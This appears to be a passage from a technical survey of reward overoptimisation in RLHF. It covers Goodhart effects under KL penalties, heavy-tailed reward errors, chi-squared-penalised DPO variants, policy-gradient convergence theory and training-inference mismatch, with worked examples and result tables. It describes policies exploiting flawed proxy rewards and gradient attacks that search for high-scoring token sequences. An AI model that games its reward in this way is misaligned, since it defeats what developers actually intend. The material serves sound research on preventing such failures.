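| 1 | 52% | 45% | 2% | 0.557 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

As β decreases, average true reward rises until β is about 0.035, where its correlation with the proxy under the trained policy reaches zero. It then falls, dropping below its starting value at about β = 0.008. Between β = 0.035 and β = 0.005, average proxy reward rises by only 0.015 while average true reward falls by 0.31. The KL divergence is 2.3 at β = 0.005, and would be only log 50, or 3.9, for a policy that always gives C. By comparison, best-of-N selection reached a KL divergence of about 10 in Gao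 and colleagues' experiments.

C overtakes A when β falls to 0.02/log(49/2), or about 0.006. Here 0.02 is C's lead over A in proxy reward, and 49/2 is the ratio of A's starting probability to C's. C's rarity is weak protection because the threshold depends only on the logarithm of that ratio. If C were a thousand times rarer, it would still overtake A at a β of about 0.002.

### Heavy-tailed errors

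The proxy reward in this example can't exceed 0.64 because there are only three responses. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error that has no upper limit. They show that how useful the KL penalty is depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Power laws and the lognormal distribution are heavy-tailed, while the normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

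Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy then has an average proxy reward as high as anyone likes and a KL divergence as close to zero as anyone likes. To construct it, they pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of scoring above t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities of responses on the same side of the threshold. The boosted responses all score more than t, so the average rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is approximately

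(c/t)·log((c/t) / P(score > t)).

With heavy tails, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. The gain stays at or above c, which can be any number.

For instance, let the probability of scoring above x be x^(−3) for x above 1, and take t = 1,000,000 and c = 1,000. The new policy gives an extreme response one time in a thousand. This raises the average proxy reward by about 1,500, at a KL divergence of 0.034. If the probability were e^(−x) instead, the same construction would raise the average reward by about 1,000, at a KL divergence of about 1,000. In the heavy-tailed case, the average of exp(r̂/β) under the reference policy is infinite for every β, so the KL-penalised objective has no maximum and the usual formula for the optimal policy doesn't apply.

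The true reward barely changes, because the new policy behaves like the reference policy 99.9% of the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average under the new policy must approach its average under the reference policy as the KL divergence goes to zero. They call the combination of unlimited proxy reward and no gain in true reward "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

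The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together during training, in which case true reward could also rise. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target by adjusting β. They argue informally that a policy can then keep raising its proxy score by making rare exploits more extreme, and that the easiest way to do this is to give up response quality.

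Bounding the reward prevents the problem, and a developer can do this by clipping the scores. But clipping creates errors if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses if its reward were clipped.

### Light-tailed errors and the need for independence

Kwa and colleagues also state that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the average true reward grows without limit as β goes to zero. The last step of their printed proof assumes the conclusion, but there is a direct argument. The weight exp((true reward + error)/β) is the product of a factor for the true reward and a factor for the error. Because the two are independent, the error's factor cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Training therefore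 raises the true reward exactly as much as optimising the true reward itself would at the same β. This argument needs tails lighter than every exponential, such as those of the normal distribution, because otherwise the normalising constant becomes infinite at small β.

Even when the proxy's errors are independent of true reward, some of the KL divergence comes from increasing the error instead of true reward. If true reward and error are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1 and 2, training at β = 1 raises mean true reward by 1 at a KL divergence of 2.5. With a perfect proxy, the same gain would require a divergence of only 0.5.

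Spurious features break the independence condition. For example, if better answers tend to be longer, an error that rewards length depends on quality. In the three-response example, the error is −0.28 for A, −0.12 for B and +0.24 for C, so it is highest for the worst response. Strong optimisation still selects C even though these errors are bounded and so have the lightest possible tails.

Dependence doesn't always do harm. If true reward and error are jointly normal, training changes the average true reward by

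(Var(true reward) + Cov(true reward, error))/β.

A positive covariance speeds up the improvement. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, true reward falls at every β if the correlation is below −0.5. But real features may not be normally distributed, and a feature that correlates with quality among ordinary responses may correlate with something else among extreme ones, as happens with C.

Requiring the error to average zero at every level of true reward is not enough either. Kwa and colleagues show this for a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. In their counterexample, true reward follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre responses, those with true reward between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. At a threshold of 10, a mediocre response can pass with an error of about five standard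 deviations, but an accurately scored response must have a true reward ten standard deviations above average. Nearly all the responses that pass are therefore mediocre. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward of passing responses goes to 0 as the threshold rises. The limit is 1, because a mediocre response with a true reward near 1 can pass with a slightly smaller error. Their conclusion still holds, since even unlimited selection raises average true reward by at most 1.

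### Tests on reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's text looked approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

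Random sampling gives little information about scores that occur less than once in 30,000 responses, so the researchers also used a gradient-based attack to search for high-scoring token sequences. The best sequence scored 2.2377 under Starling. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35, because Llama almost never produces such text. The paper reports a gain in average reward of 0.0257, but its printed formula, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), gives 0.019. The printed result would be correct if Llama's average reward were −0.3329, so a minus sign is probably missing. Either gain is tiny, and selecting high-scoring samples would raise the average reward far more at the same divergence.

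These tests measure the tail of the total reward, so they give only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a heavy-tailed error would normally make the total heavy-tailed too, but they could search only a minute fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. The researchers had to create heavy-tailed rewards artificially for their experiments.

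If errors are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and true reward are not independent. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models.

### Coverage of one policy or of every policy

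Even with bounded rewards and a correctly specified reward class, the KL penalty can be too weak to prevent overoptimisation. Huang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation occurs mostly because existing algorithms use the information in the comparisons badly, rather than because the comparisons contain too little of it.

The argument uses the coverage coefficient C(π), the average of π/π_ref over responses sampled from π. A guarantee based on single-policy coverage depends only on C(π*), while one based on all-policy coverage, such as DPO's, depends on the largest C(π) in the policy class.

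Let ε be the fitted reward's root-mean-square error in reward differences under the reference policy. Under another policy π, the average error can be as large as about √C(π)·ε. Suppose that training maximises the fitted reward minus β·C(π). Whatever the value of C,

√C·ε − β·C ≤ ε²/(4β),

so a policy can gain at most ε²/(4β) from overrated responses after paying the penalty. The KL penalty gives no such limit. KL divergence is never more than log C, and √C·ε − β·log C grows indefinitely as C increases. In the earlier hypothetical example, with C = 100 and ε = 0.05, the reward model could overrate the policy by 0.5. At β = 0.05 the KL penalty charges it 0.23, which is less than the possible error, while the coverage penalty charges 5.

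The comparison policy pays the penalty too, and the fitted reward may underrate it. Adding these costs gives, up to constant factors,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √C(π*)·ε + β·C(π*) + ε²/β.

None of the three terms depends on the coverage of other policies. Choosing β = ε/√C(π*) makes each term equal to √C(π*)·ε. Since ε² shrinks in proportion to log|Π|/n, this produces the bound quoted at the start of the report. A developer who doesn't know C(π*) can set β proportional to ε, but the bound then grows with C(π*) rather than √C(π*). If C(π*) is 100, the guarantee is about ten times weaker.

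C(π) equals 1 plus the χ² divergence, which is usually defined as the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² under the reference policy. Penalising χ² divergence is therefore a form of pessimism, because the penalty is larger for policies about which the fitted reward could be more wrong. Zhu and colleagues' method for linear rewards searches over all plausible weights, whereas this penalty requires only a response's probabilities under the policy and the reference policy.

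The χ² penalty also limits the damage from heavy tails. The policy in the power-law example has a KL divergence of only 0.034 but a coverage coefficient of about 10^12. Whenever the proxy reward has a finite standard deviation under π_ref, a policy can raise the average proxy reward by at most √(C − 1) standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues prove related bounds for the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as a limiting case and log C as the case of order 2. They show that for tails that shrink like exp(−x^θ), including the heavy-tailed cases with θ below 1, the gain in proxy reward is finite under a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence.

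Best-of-N selection has a similar limit, because it can multiply a response's probability by at most N. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with artificial heavy tails and with attacks on reward models, higher-order Rényi penalties reduced proxy inflation and kept the proxy closer to a gold reward than KL did. The theorems bound only how far the proxy can rise, so they don't guarantee any gain in true reward.

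### A one-line change to DPO

Huang and colleagues build this penalty into a variant of DPO called χPO. Write ρ for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). χPO replaces DPO's implicit reward, β·log ρ, with

β·(ρ + log ρ),

and fits the policy to the comparisons with the same loss, apart from clipping very large differences. Under DPO, a response whose reward is 1 higher than another's can have its relative probability multiplied by e^(1/β), which is about 5 × 10^8 at β = 0.05. Under χPO, a policy that is optimal for rewards between 0 and 1 never raises a response's probability by more than a factor of about 1 + 1/β, or 21. The log ρ term remains because a χ² penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward can't then be recovered from the policy. The resulting policy maximises its own implicit reward minus both penalties, which is why the change is enough to produce pessimism.

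An example in the paper has four responses and n comparisons. An ordinary answer has a true reward of 0.5, and the reference policy gives it half the time. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n), and the learner knows that one is worth 1 and the other 0. A bad answer worth 0 makes up the rest. With n = 1,000, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The learner then has no way to tell them apart and may fit a reward that favours the wrong one. The policies in that event are:

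| β | DPO: wrong rare answer | DPO: true reward | χPO: wrong rare answer | χPO: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 2.4% | 0.49 |

The reference policy has a true reward of 0.25, so DPO at β = 0.05 is much worse than no training. A carefully chosen β of about 0.14 would limit DPO's shortfall against the ordinary answer to 0.03. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that tuning β cannot fix DPO in general. The example also relies on an unlucky guess between the two rare answers. If the learner picked one at random, DPO at β = 0.05 would average about 0.5, the same as the ordinary answer. Pessimism therefore prevents the bad outcome here but doesn't raise the average.

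DPO at β = 0.05 also makes every response in this dataset less likely, and the ordinary answer falls from 50% to 4%. Several researchers have noticed that DPO can lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes SquaredPO, a different replacement for KL intended to prevent this, and presents it as more robust to overoptimisation than DPO.

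Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's summaries beat a baseline, and the researchers averaged the results over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
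| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the methods performed about equally. χPO's advantage is that it better tolerates a bad choice of β or too much training, which matters because a developer can't easily tell when to stop. Still, its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8.5 points after four passes. The theorem does not predict this decline because it concerns the exact maximiser of the training objective.

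### What χPO still assumes

The guarantee requires labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model and a policy class that contains the optimal policy for the penalised objective. χPO doesn't correct biased labels. If annotators in the three-response example chose exactly according to the proxy reward, χPO with unlimited data would learn the best policy for that proxy. At its best β, the average true reward would be 0.872, compared with 0.862 under the KL penalty, and C would make up half of the responses only once β fell to about 0.0007. C would still dominate as β approached zero. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to labels that have been corrupted, or randomised to protect annotators' privacy, but the extension doesn't help when annotators consistently prefer worse responses.

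Without the Bradley-Terry assumption, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy from single-policy coverage alone. When preferences can form cycles, there may be no best response, so theorists look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover such a policy well, with a coverage coefficient of at most 2. Every algorithm falls short by at least 1/8 on one of them, however many comparisons it is given. To confirm that no other policy beats a given one, the learner must know how the other policies perform against it, and the data may not cover them.

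The assumption violated most often in deployed training is that the compared responses come from the reference policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali et al., 2026) tests a violation in a simulation with three possible responses. The best response made up 93% of the responses in the data, but the reference policy gave it only once in 4,000 times. χPO treats a reward estimate as less reliable when the reference policy rarely gives that response. It therefore discounted the high estimate for the best response and chose a worse one, although the data provided a more accurate estimate for the best response than for any other.

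Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, which measures uncertainty by disagreement. It splits the comparisons into separate parts, trains a DPO-style model on each, and weights every response by the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, after an adjustment for each prompt. They compared the methods on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. On a standard set of instructions, the trained models' answers beat those of their starting models at these rates, each measured at the method's best point in training:

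| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with an added imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

χPO still improved both models considerably without its theoretical guarantee. PEPO's own guarantee depends on single-policy coverage by the actual data, whatever their source, but the bound also grows with the number of prompts and the number of possible responses. Both numbers are so large for a language model that the bound gives no useful figure. PEPO also doesn't produce a single trained model that a developer could train further. Barla and colleagues list as an open problem a DPO-like method that works for general policy classes, needs only single-policy coverage and doesn't need to know where the data came from.

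## Convergence of policy-gradient training in theory and in language models

The theorems about χPO and the KL penalty assume exact optimisation, but policy-gradient methods such as PPO make many small changes to the policy's parameters and only approach a maximum. Theorists have proved that in simple settings these changes eventually lead to the policy with the highest proxy reward, but this can take extremely long when high-scoring responses are initially rare.

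### The gradient for one response

The simplest setting has one prompt, a finite list of responses and a separate parameter θ_y for each response. The softmax function turns the parameters into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ_z exp(θ_z).

Raising θ_y by a small amount h raises π(y) by h·π(y)·(1 − π(y)) and lowers the probability of every other response z by h·π(y)·π(z). Write r̄ for the policy's average proxy reward. Multiplying each change in probability by the reward of that response and adding them up shows that r̄ changes by h times

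π(y)·r̂(y) − π(y)·Σ_z π(z)·r̂(z) = π(y)·(r̂(y) − r̄).

The right-hand side is the gradient for the response y. Because of its first factor, training reinforces a response in proportion to how often the policy already gives it. The second factor, the advantage, is positive when y scores above average.

Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and every other response has a reward of 0.5. If the policy gives the better response one time in a million, its gradient is 0.0000005, and at a learning rate of 0.4 its probability takes about 2.5 million steps to double. If the policy gives it 10% of the time, and the rest of the probability is spread over many responses, doubling takes about 34 steps. By comparison, the exact solution of the KL-penalised problem at β = 0.025 would give the one-in-a-million response 99.8% of the time.

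Real training estimates the gradient from sampled responses. A batch of 4,096 samples has a 0.4% chance of containing the rare response. When the response does appear, it gets a much larger push than the exact gradient would give it, but the average push over many batches is the same.

### Global convergence and its speed

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that gradient ascent converges to an optimal policy when every action in every state has its own parameter, the gradients are exact and the learning rate is small enough. This needed proof because the average reward is not a concave function of the parameters, and gradient ascent on a non-concave function can get stuck at a poor solution. The theorem covers problems with many successive decisions, provided every state has a positive probability of being the starting state in training.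 It does not give a rate of convergence, and they conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives a convergence rate. For a single prompt and a learning rate of 0.4, the shortfall in average reward after t steps is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best response has at any point in training.

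The proof uses the gradient's component for the best response, which equals that response's probability times the current shortfall δ. The probability is at least c, so the whole gradient has length at least cδ. Each step raises the average reward by at least a fifth of the gradient's squared length, so the shortfall drops by at least c²δ²/5. Repeating this for t steps gives the bound. The theorem of Agarwal and colleagues ensures that c is not zero.

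If K responses are equally likely at the start, c is 1/K. With 1,000 responses, the bound guarantees a shortfall of at most 0.1 only after 50 million steps. If the best response starts with a probability of one in a million, the bound is at least 5 × 10^12/t. For a language model with more than 10^510 possible responses, the bound is too large to be useful.

The starting policy can greatly affect how long convergence takes. Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient ascent on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. Starting from 1%, 5% and 94%, it moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. At the start of that second run, the gradient for the second-best action was more than four times that for the best. Once the policy mostly chose the second-best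 action, the average reward was near 0.9 and the best action's advantage had shrunk to about 0.1.

Problems with many successive decisions can be far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a chain of states with at most three actions each. Even with exact gradients and all actions equally likely at the start, the number of steps needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is at least

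(c₁/η)·|S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ))).

Here η is the learning rate, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. The discount factor γ determines how far ahead rewards count, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) decisions. The exponent is itself exponential because the time to learn each main state in the chain is about the learning time of the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If the first main state takes 1,000 steps to learn, the one ten such links later takes about 10^173 steps, ignoring constants.

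This lower bound does not apply to RLHF when the whole response counts as one action, because there is then only one decision. It could matter when each token counts as a decision, but the theorem concerns one specially built problem, and nobody has shown that language tasks share its structure.

Two other methods converge faster in theory. The natural policy gradient rescales the update so that the factor π(y) disappears, and each step multiplies a response's probability by exp(η × advantage) before normalising. The probability of the one-in-a-million response would then double in about four steps, but for a language model the method requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. Mei and colleagues proved that an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, makes convergence exponentially fast. This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform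 reference policy, so training converges to the optimum of the penalised objective. The rate still depends on the probability of the least likely action, which is close to zero in a language model.

### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how the reward model affects the speed of training. They define reward variance as the variance of the proxy reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt:

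Var(r̂) = E[(r̂(y) − r̄)²].

The variance of the reward equals half the average squared difference in score between two responses drawn independently from the policy. In the single-prompt setting, the squared length of the gradient is Σ π(y)²·(r̂(y) − r̄)², where π(y) is the probability of response y, r̂(y) is its score, and r̄ is the average score under the policy. Replacing π(y)² with the larger π(y) turns this sum into the variance, so the gradient's length is at most the standard deviation of the reward. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to produce, no small change in the parameters improves the average score much.

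The main theorem extends this to any network that generates text token by token through a softmax. Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts before training. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order V^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies the lower bound by ten. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the proxy. To prove it, Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

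*MMR1* (2025) gives a complementary result for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. The expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance, and the researchers use this to choose training prompts.

Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of response pairs that the model ranks correctly. It ignores how far apart the model scores the two responses. Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy with a separate parameter for each response, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward rise arbitrarily slowly. Another reward model, with an accuracy of at most 2 divided by the number of responses, makes the true reward rise much faster.

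For instance, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely responses. One reward model ranks them all correctly, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.001. Another gives the best response a score of 1 and ranks the rest in reverse order, with scores between 0 and 0.001. The second model ranks only 999 of the 499,500 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 0.2%, but its gradient for the best response is about 2,000 times as large. It correctly ranks every pair that includes the best response, and those are the only pairs that matter here. Both models eventually lead to the same policy.

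A developer could fix this example by multiplying the first model's scores by 1,000, but scaling would not always work. A reward model may use most of its range on responses the policy almost never gives and assign nearly equal scores to the likely ones. Scaling also amplifies the noise in sampled gradients, and it did not change the overall pattern in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues. Under a KL penalty, multiplying the reward by 1,000 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 1,000.

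### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of response pairs written by the policy itself and pairs from UltraFeedback. A sixth proxy ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did, but with compressed gaps between its scores. The researchers put all the rewards on the same scale before comparing their variances.

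| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate reward model with compressed reward gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative signs mean little, because the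 researchers tested only a few reward models and built one of them to be accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

High reward variance does not guarantee a high true reward either. A second experiment used four public reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train several language models with up to 3 billion. The least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but not in true reward. The best reward model differed between language models, as another theorem in the paper predicts.

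A high benchmark score for a reward model does not guarantee that a policy trained with that model will perform well. The benchmark measures how well the reward model ranks other models' responses, while policy-gradient training depends on the size of the differences between its scores for the policy's own responses. Best-of-N selection uses only the ranking, so a reward model with perfect ranking accuracy is always optimal for it.

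In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) examine which reward errors matter in policy-gradient training. An error on a response that still scores below the policy's average usually does no harm, because training still makes that response less likely. Errors on very improbable responses also have little effect, even with exact gradients, but the theorem guarantees this only for a limited training time. The maximum initial probability it allows for such responses shrinks exponentially as that time grows.

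Some reward errors speed up training. A response with a mediocre true reward can absorb most of the probability before training finds a better one, as in the three-action example of Mei and colleagues. Scoring the mediocre response too low avoids this delay. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The relative saving may be more modest, because their bounds on training time with and without the error differ by a factor that scales as the best response's starting probability to the power −1/13. That factor is about 3 when the starting probability is one in a million.

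The same effect appeared in Qwen3-1.7B when it was trained to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could leave the model satisfying only the easier one, while rewarding only outputs that satisfied both could teach it both. When the constraints were similarly difficult, either scheme tended to work.

Shang and colleagues also tried to build a better benchmark. Their adjusted accuracy does not count a ranking mistake when the worse response scores below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

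### PPO, GRPO and shared parameters

PPO samples a batch of responses and then takes several gradient steps on it. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy at the start of the batch, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where clip replaces a value outside the range with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% adds nothing to the objective, so its gradient becomes zero. PPO usually relies on a second network to estimate the average reward from which it calculates A.

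Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping but drops the second network. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage assigned to every token in that response. If one response in a group of eight scores 1 and the others 0, its advantage is 2.65 and theirs is −0.38. The advantages would be the same if it scored 0.001. GRPO therefore does not simply maximise the average proxy reward, and a tiny error in the reward model can count as much as a large real difference. If all eight responses score the same, the group contributes no reward signal, and a one-in-a-million success would appear in about one group in 125,000. Razin and colleagues ran experiments with GRPO, but their theorem does not cover this normalisation.

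The convergence theorems also rely on a separate parameter for each response, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose each response has a feature vector φ(y) and its parameter is replaced by the dot product φ(y)·θ. Shang and colleagues show that this quantity then changes at the rate

Σ_z π(z)·(r̂(z) − r̄)·(φ(z)·φ(y)).

When responses share parameters, reinforcing one also reinforces others with similar features. Suppose a response has probability 10% and an advantage of 0.5, and the dot product of its feature vector with that of the one-in-a-million response is 0.5. It then contributes 0.025 to the rare response's growth, which is 50,000 times the rare response's own contribution when its feature vector has length 1. Shared parameters can make training much faster than the simple theory implies, but they can also spread a rewarded trait to responses that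 training never scored.

Policy-gradient training may never converge to the best response if that response's features have a negative dot product with those of a mediocre one, because reinforcing the mediocre one then lowers the probability of the best one. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that earlier theory had left open whether the standard method converges with linear features, even when the reward is exactly linear in them. Convergence rates exist for sampled gradients, but *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) calls the methods from this theory impractical.

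### Different probabilities in generation and training

Large-scale training normally uses one program to generate responses quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same parameters, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The samples therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one being updated. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses.

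*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch with VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match those of the training program bit for bit. In Qwen3-1.7B with ordinary software, the average discrepancy was small, but for a few tokens the log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, which means the probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7. The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on maths problems with REINFORCE. With ordinary software, the training reward began to fall after step 280, from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on a held-out competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With matched probabilities, the training reward reached 0.753 and the competition score reached 0.534.

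GRPO's clipping did not prevent the problem. On Qwen3-1.7B, the run with matched software kept a training reward of about 0.93. The ordinary run fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after about step 1,665. In that run, the training program had recalculated the old probabilities in ρ. When they came from the generation program instead, the reward did not collapse to nearly zero, but it still dropped to roughly 0.4. One reason is that an update can raise a token's probability in one program and lower it in the other. In a separate check on the first ten training steps, 17.3% of tokens moved in the wrong direction, compared with none when the software matched.

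The proxy reward itself fell in these runs, unlike in overoptimisation, but a developer could still mistake the collapse for a fault in the reward. When the training program recalculated the probabilities, standard estimates of KL divergence gave no early warning. They stayed close to those of the matched run for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling.

The most common remedy is to multiply each token's update by k, the token's probability in the training program divided by its probability in the generation program. This corrects the bias on average, but a few very large values of k can dominate the gradient, so developers usually cap k at a fixed value. In the VeXact experiments, a run that capped k and discarded responses with too large a total mismatch closely tracked the matched run.

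Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a fixed cap acts on the wrong tokens. If p is the token's probability in the training program and its odds there are m times its odds in the generation program, then

k = p + (1 − p)·m.

With m = 11, k is 6 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.1 for one with p = 0.99. Capping k at 2 would therefore limit the first token but not the second, although the programs disagree equally about both. The spread of m on a log scale hardly depended on p in their measurements, so they cap m instead, which amounts to capping k at 1 + λ(1 − p) for some constant λ. They compared corrections on three mixture-of-experts models, and this one gave the highest average accuracy over five maths benchmarks.

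Other developers reduce the mismatch at its source. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) produces identical probabilities in both programs for Qwen3-8B, with faster convergence and higher reward in a maths training run. However, fixing the order of every calculation usually slows generation. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), some systems instead generate responses at lower numerical precision to save time and rely on corrections afterwards. Reports on two recent models describe such corrections. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) caps the weights and makes both programs use the same experts, and *P1-VL* (2026) masks whole responses according to the geometric mean of their weights.

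### Faster convergence on a flawed reward

All these improvements help training maximise the proxy. In the three-response example from the previous section, response C has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward. Exact gradient ascent on the proxy, with no KL penalty, a separate parameter for each response and a learning rate of 0.4, goes as follows:

| Steps | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
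|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 86% | 12% | 1.4% | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 98.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 0% | 99.7% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At first, the gradient for A is about 19 times the gradient for C because A is much more common. C soon becomes rarer and overtakes A only after roughly 78,000 steps. A developer who stopped after 10,000 steps would get a true reward of 0.90, more than the exact KL-penalised solution gives at any β. The convergence theorem holds throughout, and it guarantees that the policy will eventually give C almost every time.

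The natural policy gradient would reach that point much sooner. After t steps, its policy is the exact KL-penalised solution with β = 1/(ηt), so stopping early has the same effect as a KL penalty. C overtakes A after about 400 steps.

Slow training protects against response C only because C starts out rare, and it would equally hold back a good response that starts out rare. Developers often run policy gradients for only a few passes through the prompts. Razin and colleagues used six in their main experiment. They found that with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner when they trained on a proxy than when they trained on the true reward, and could even fall.

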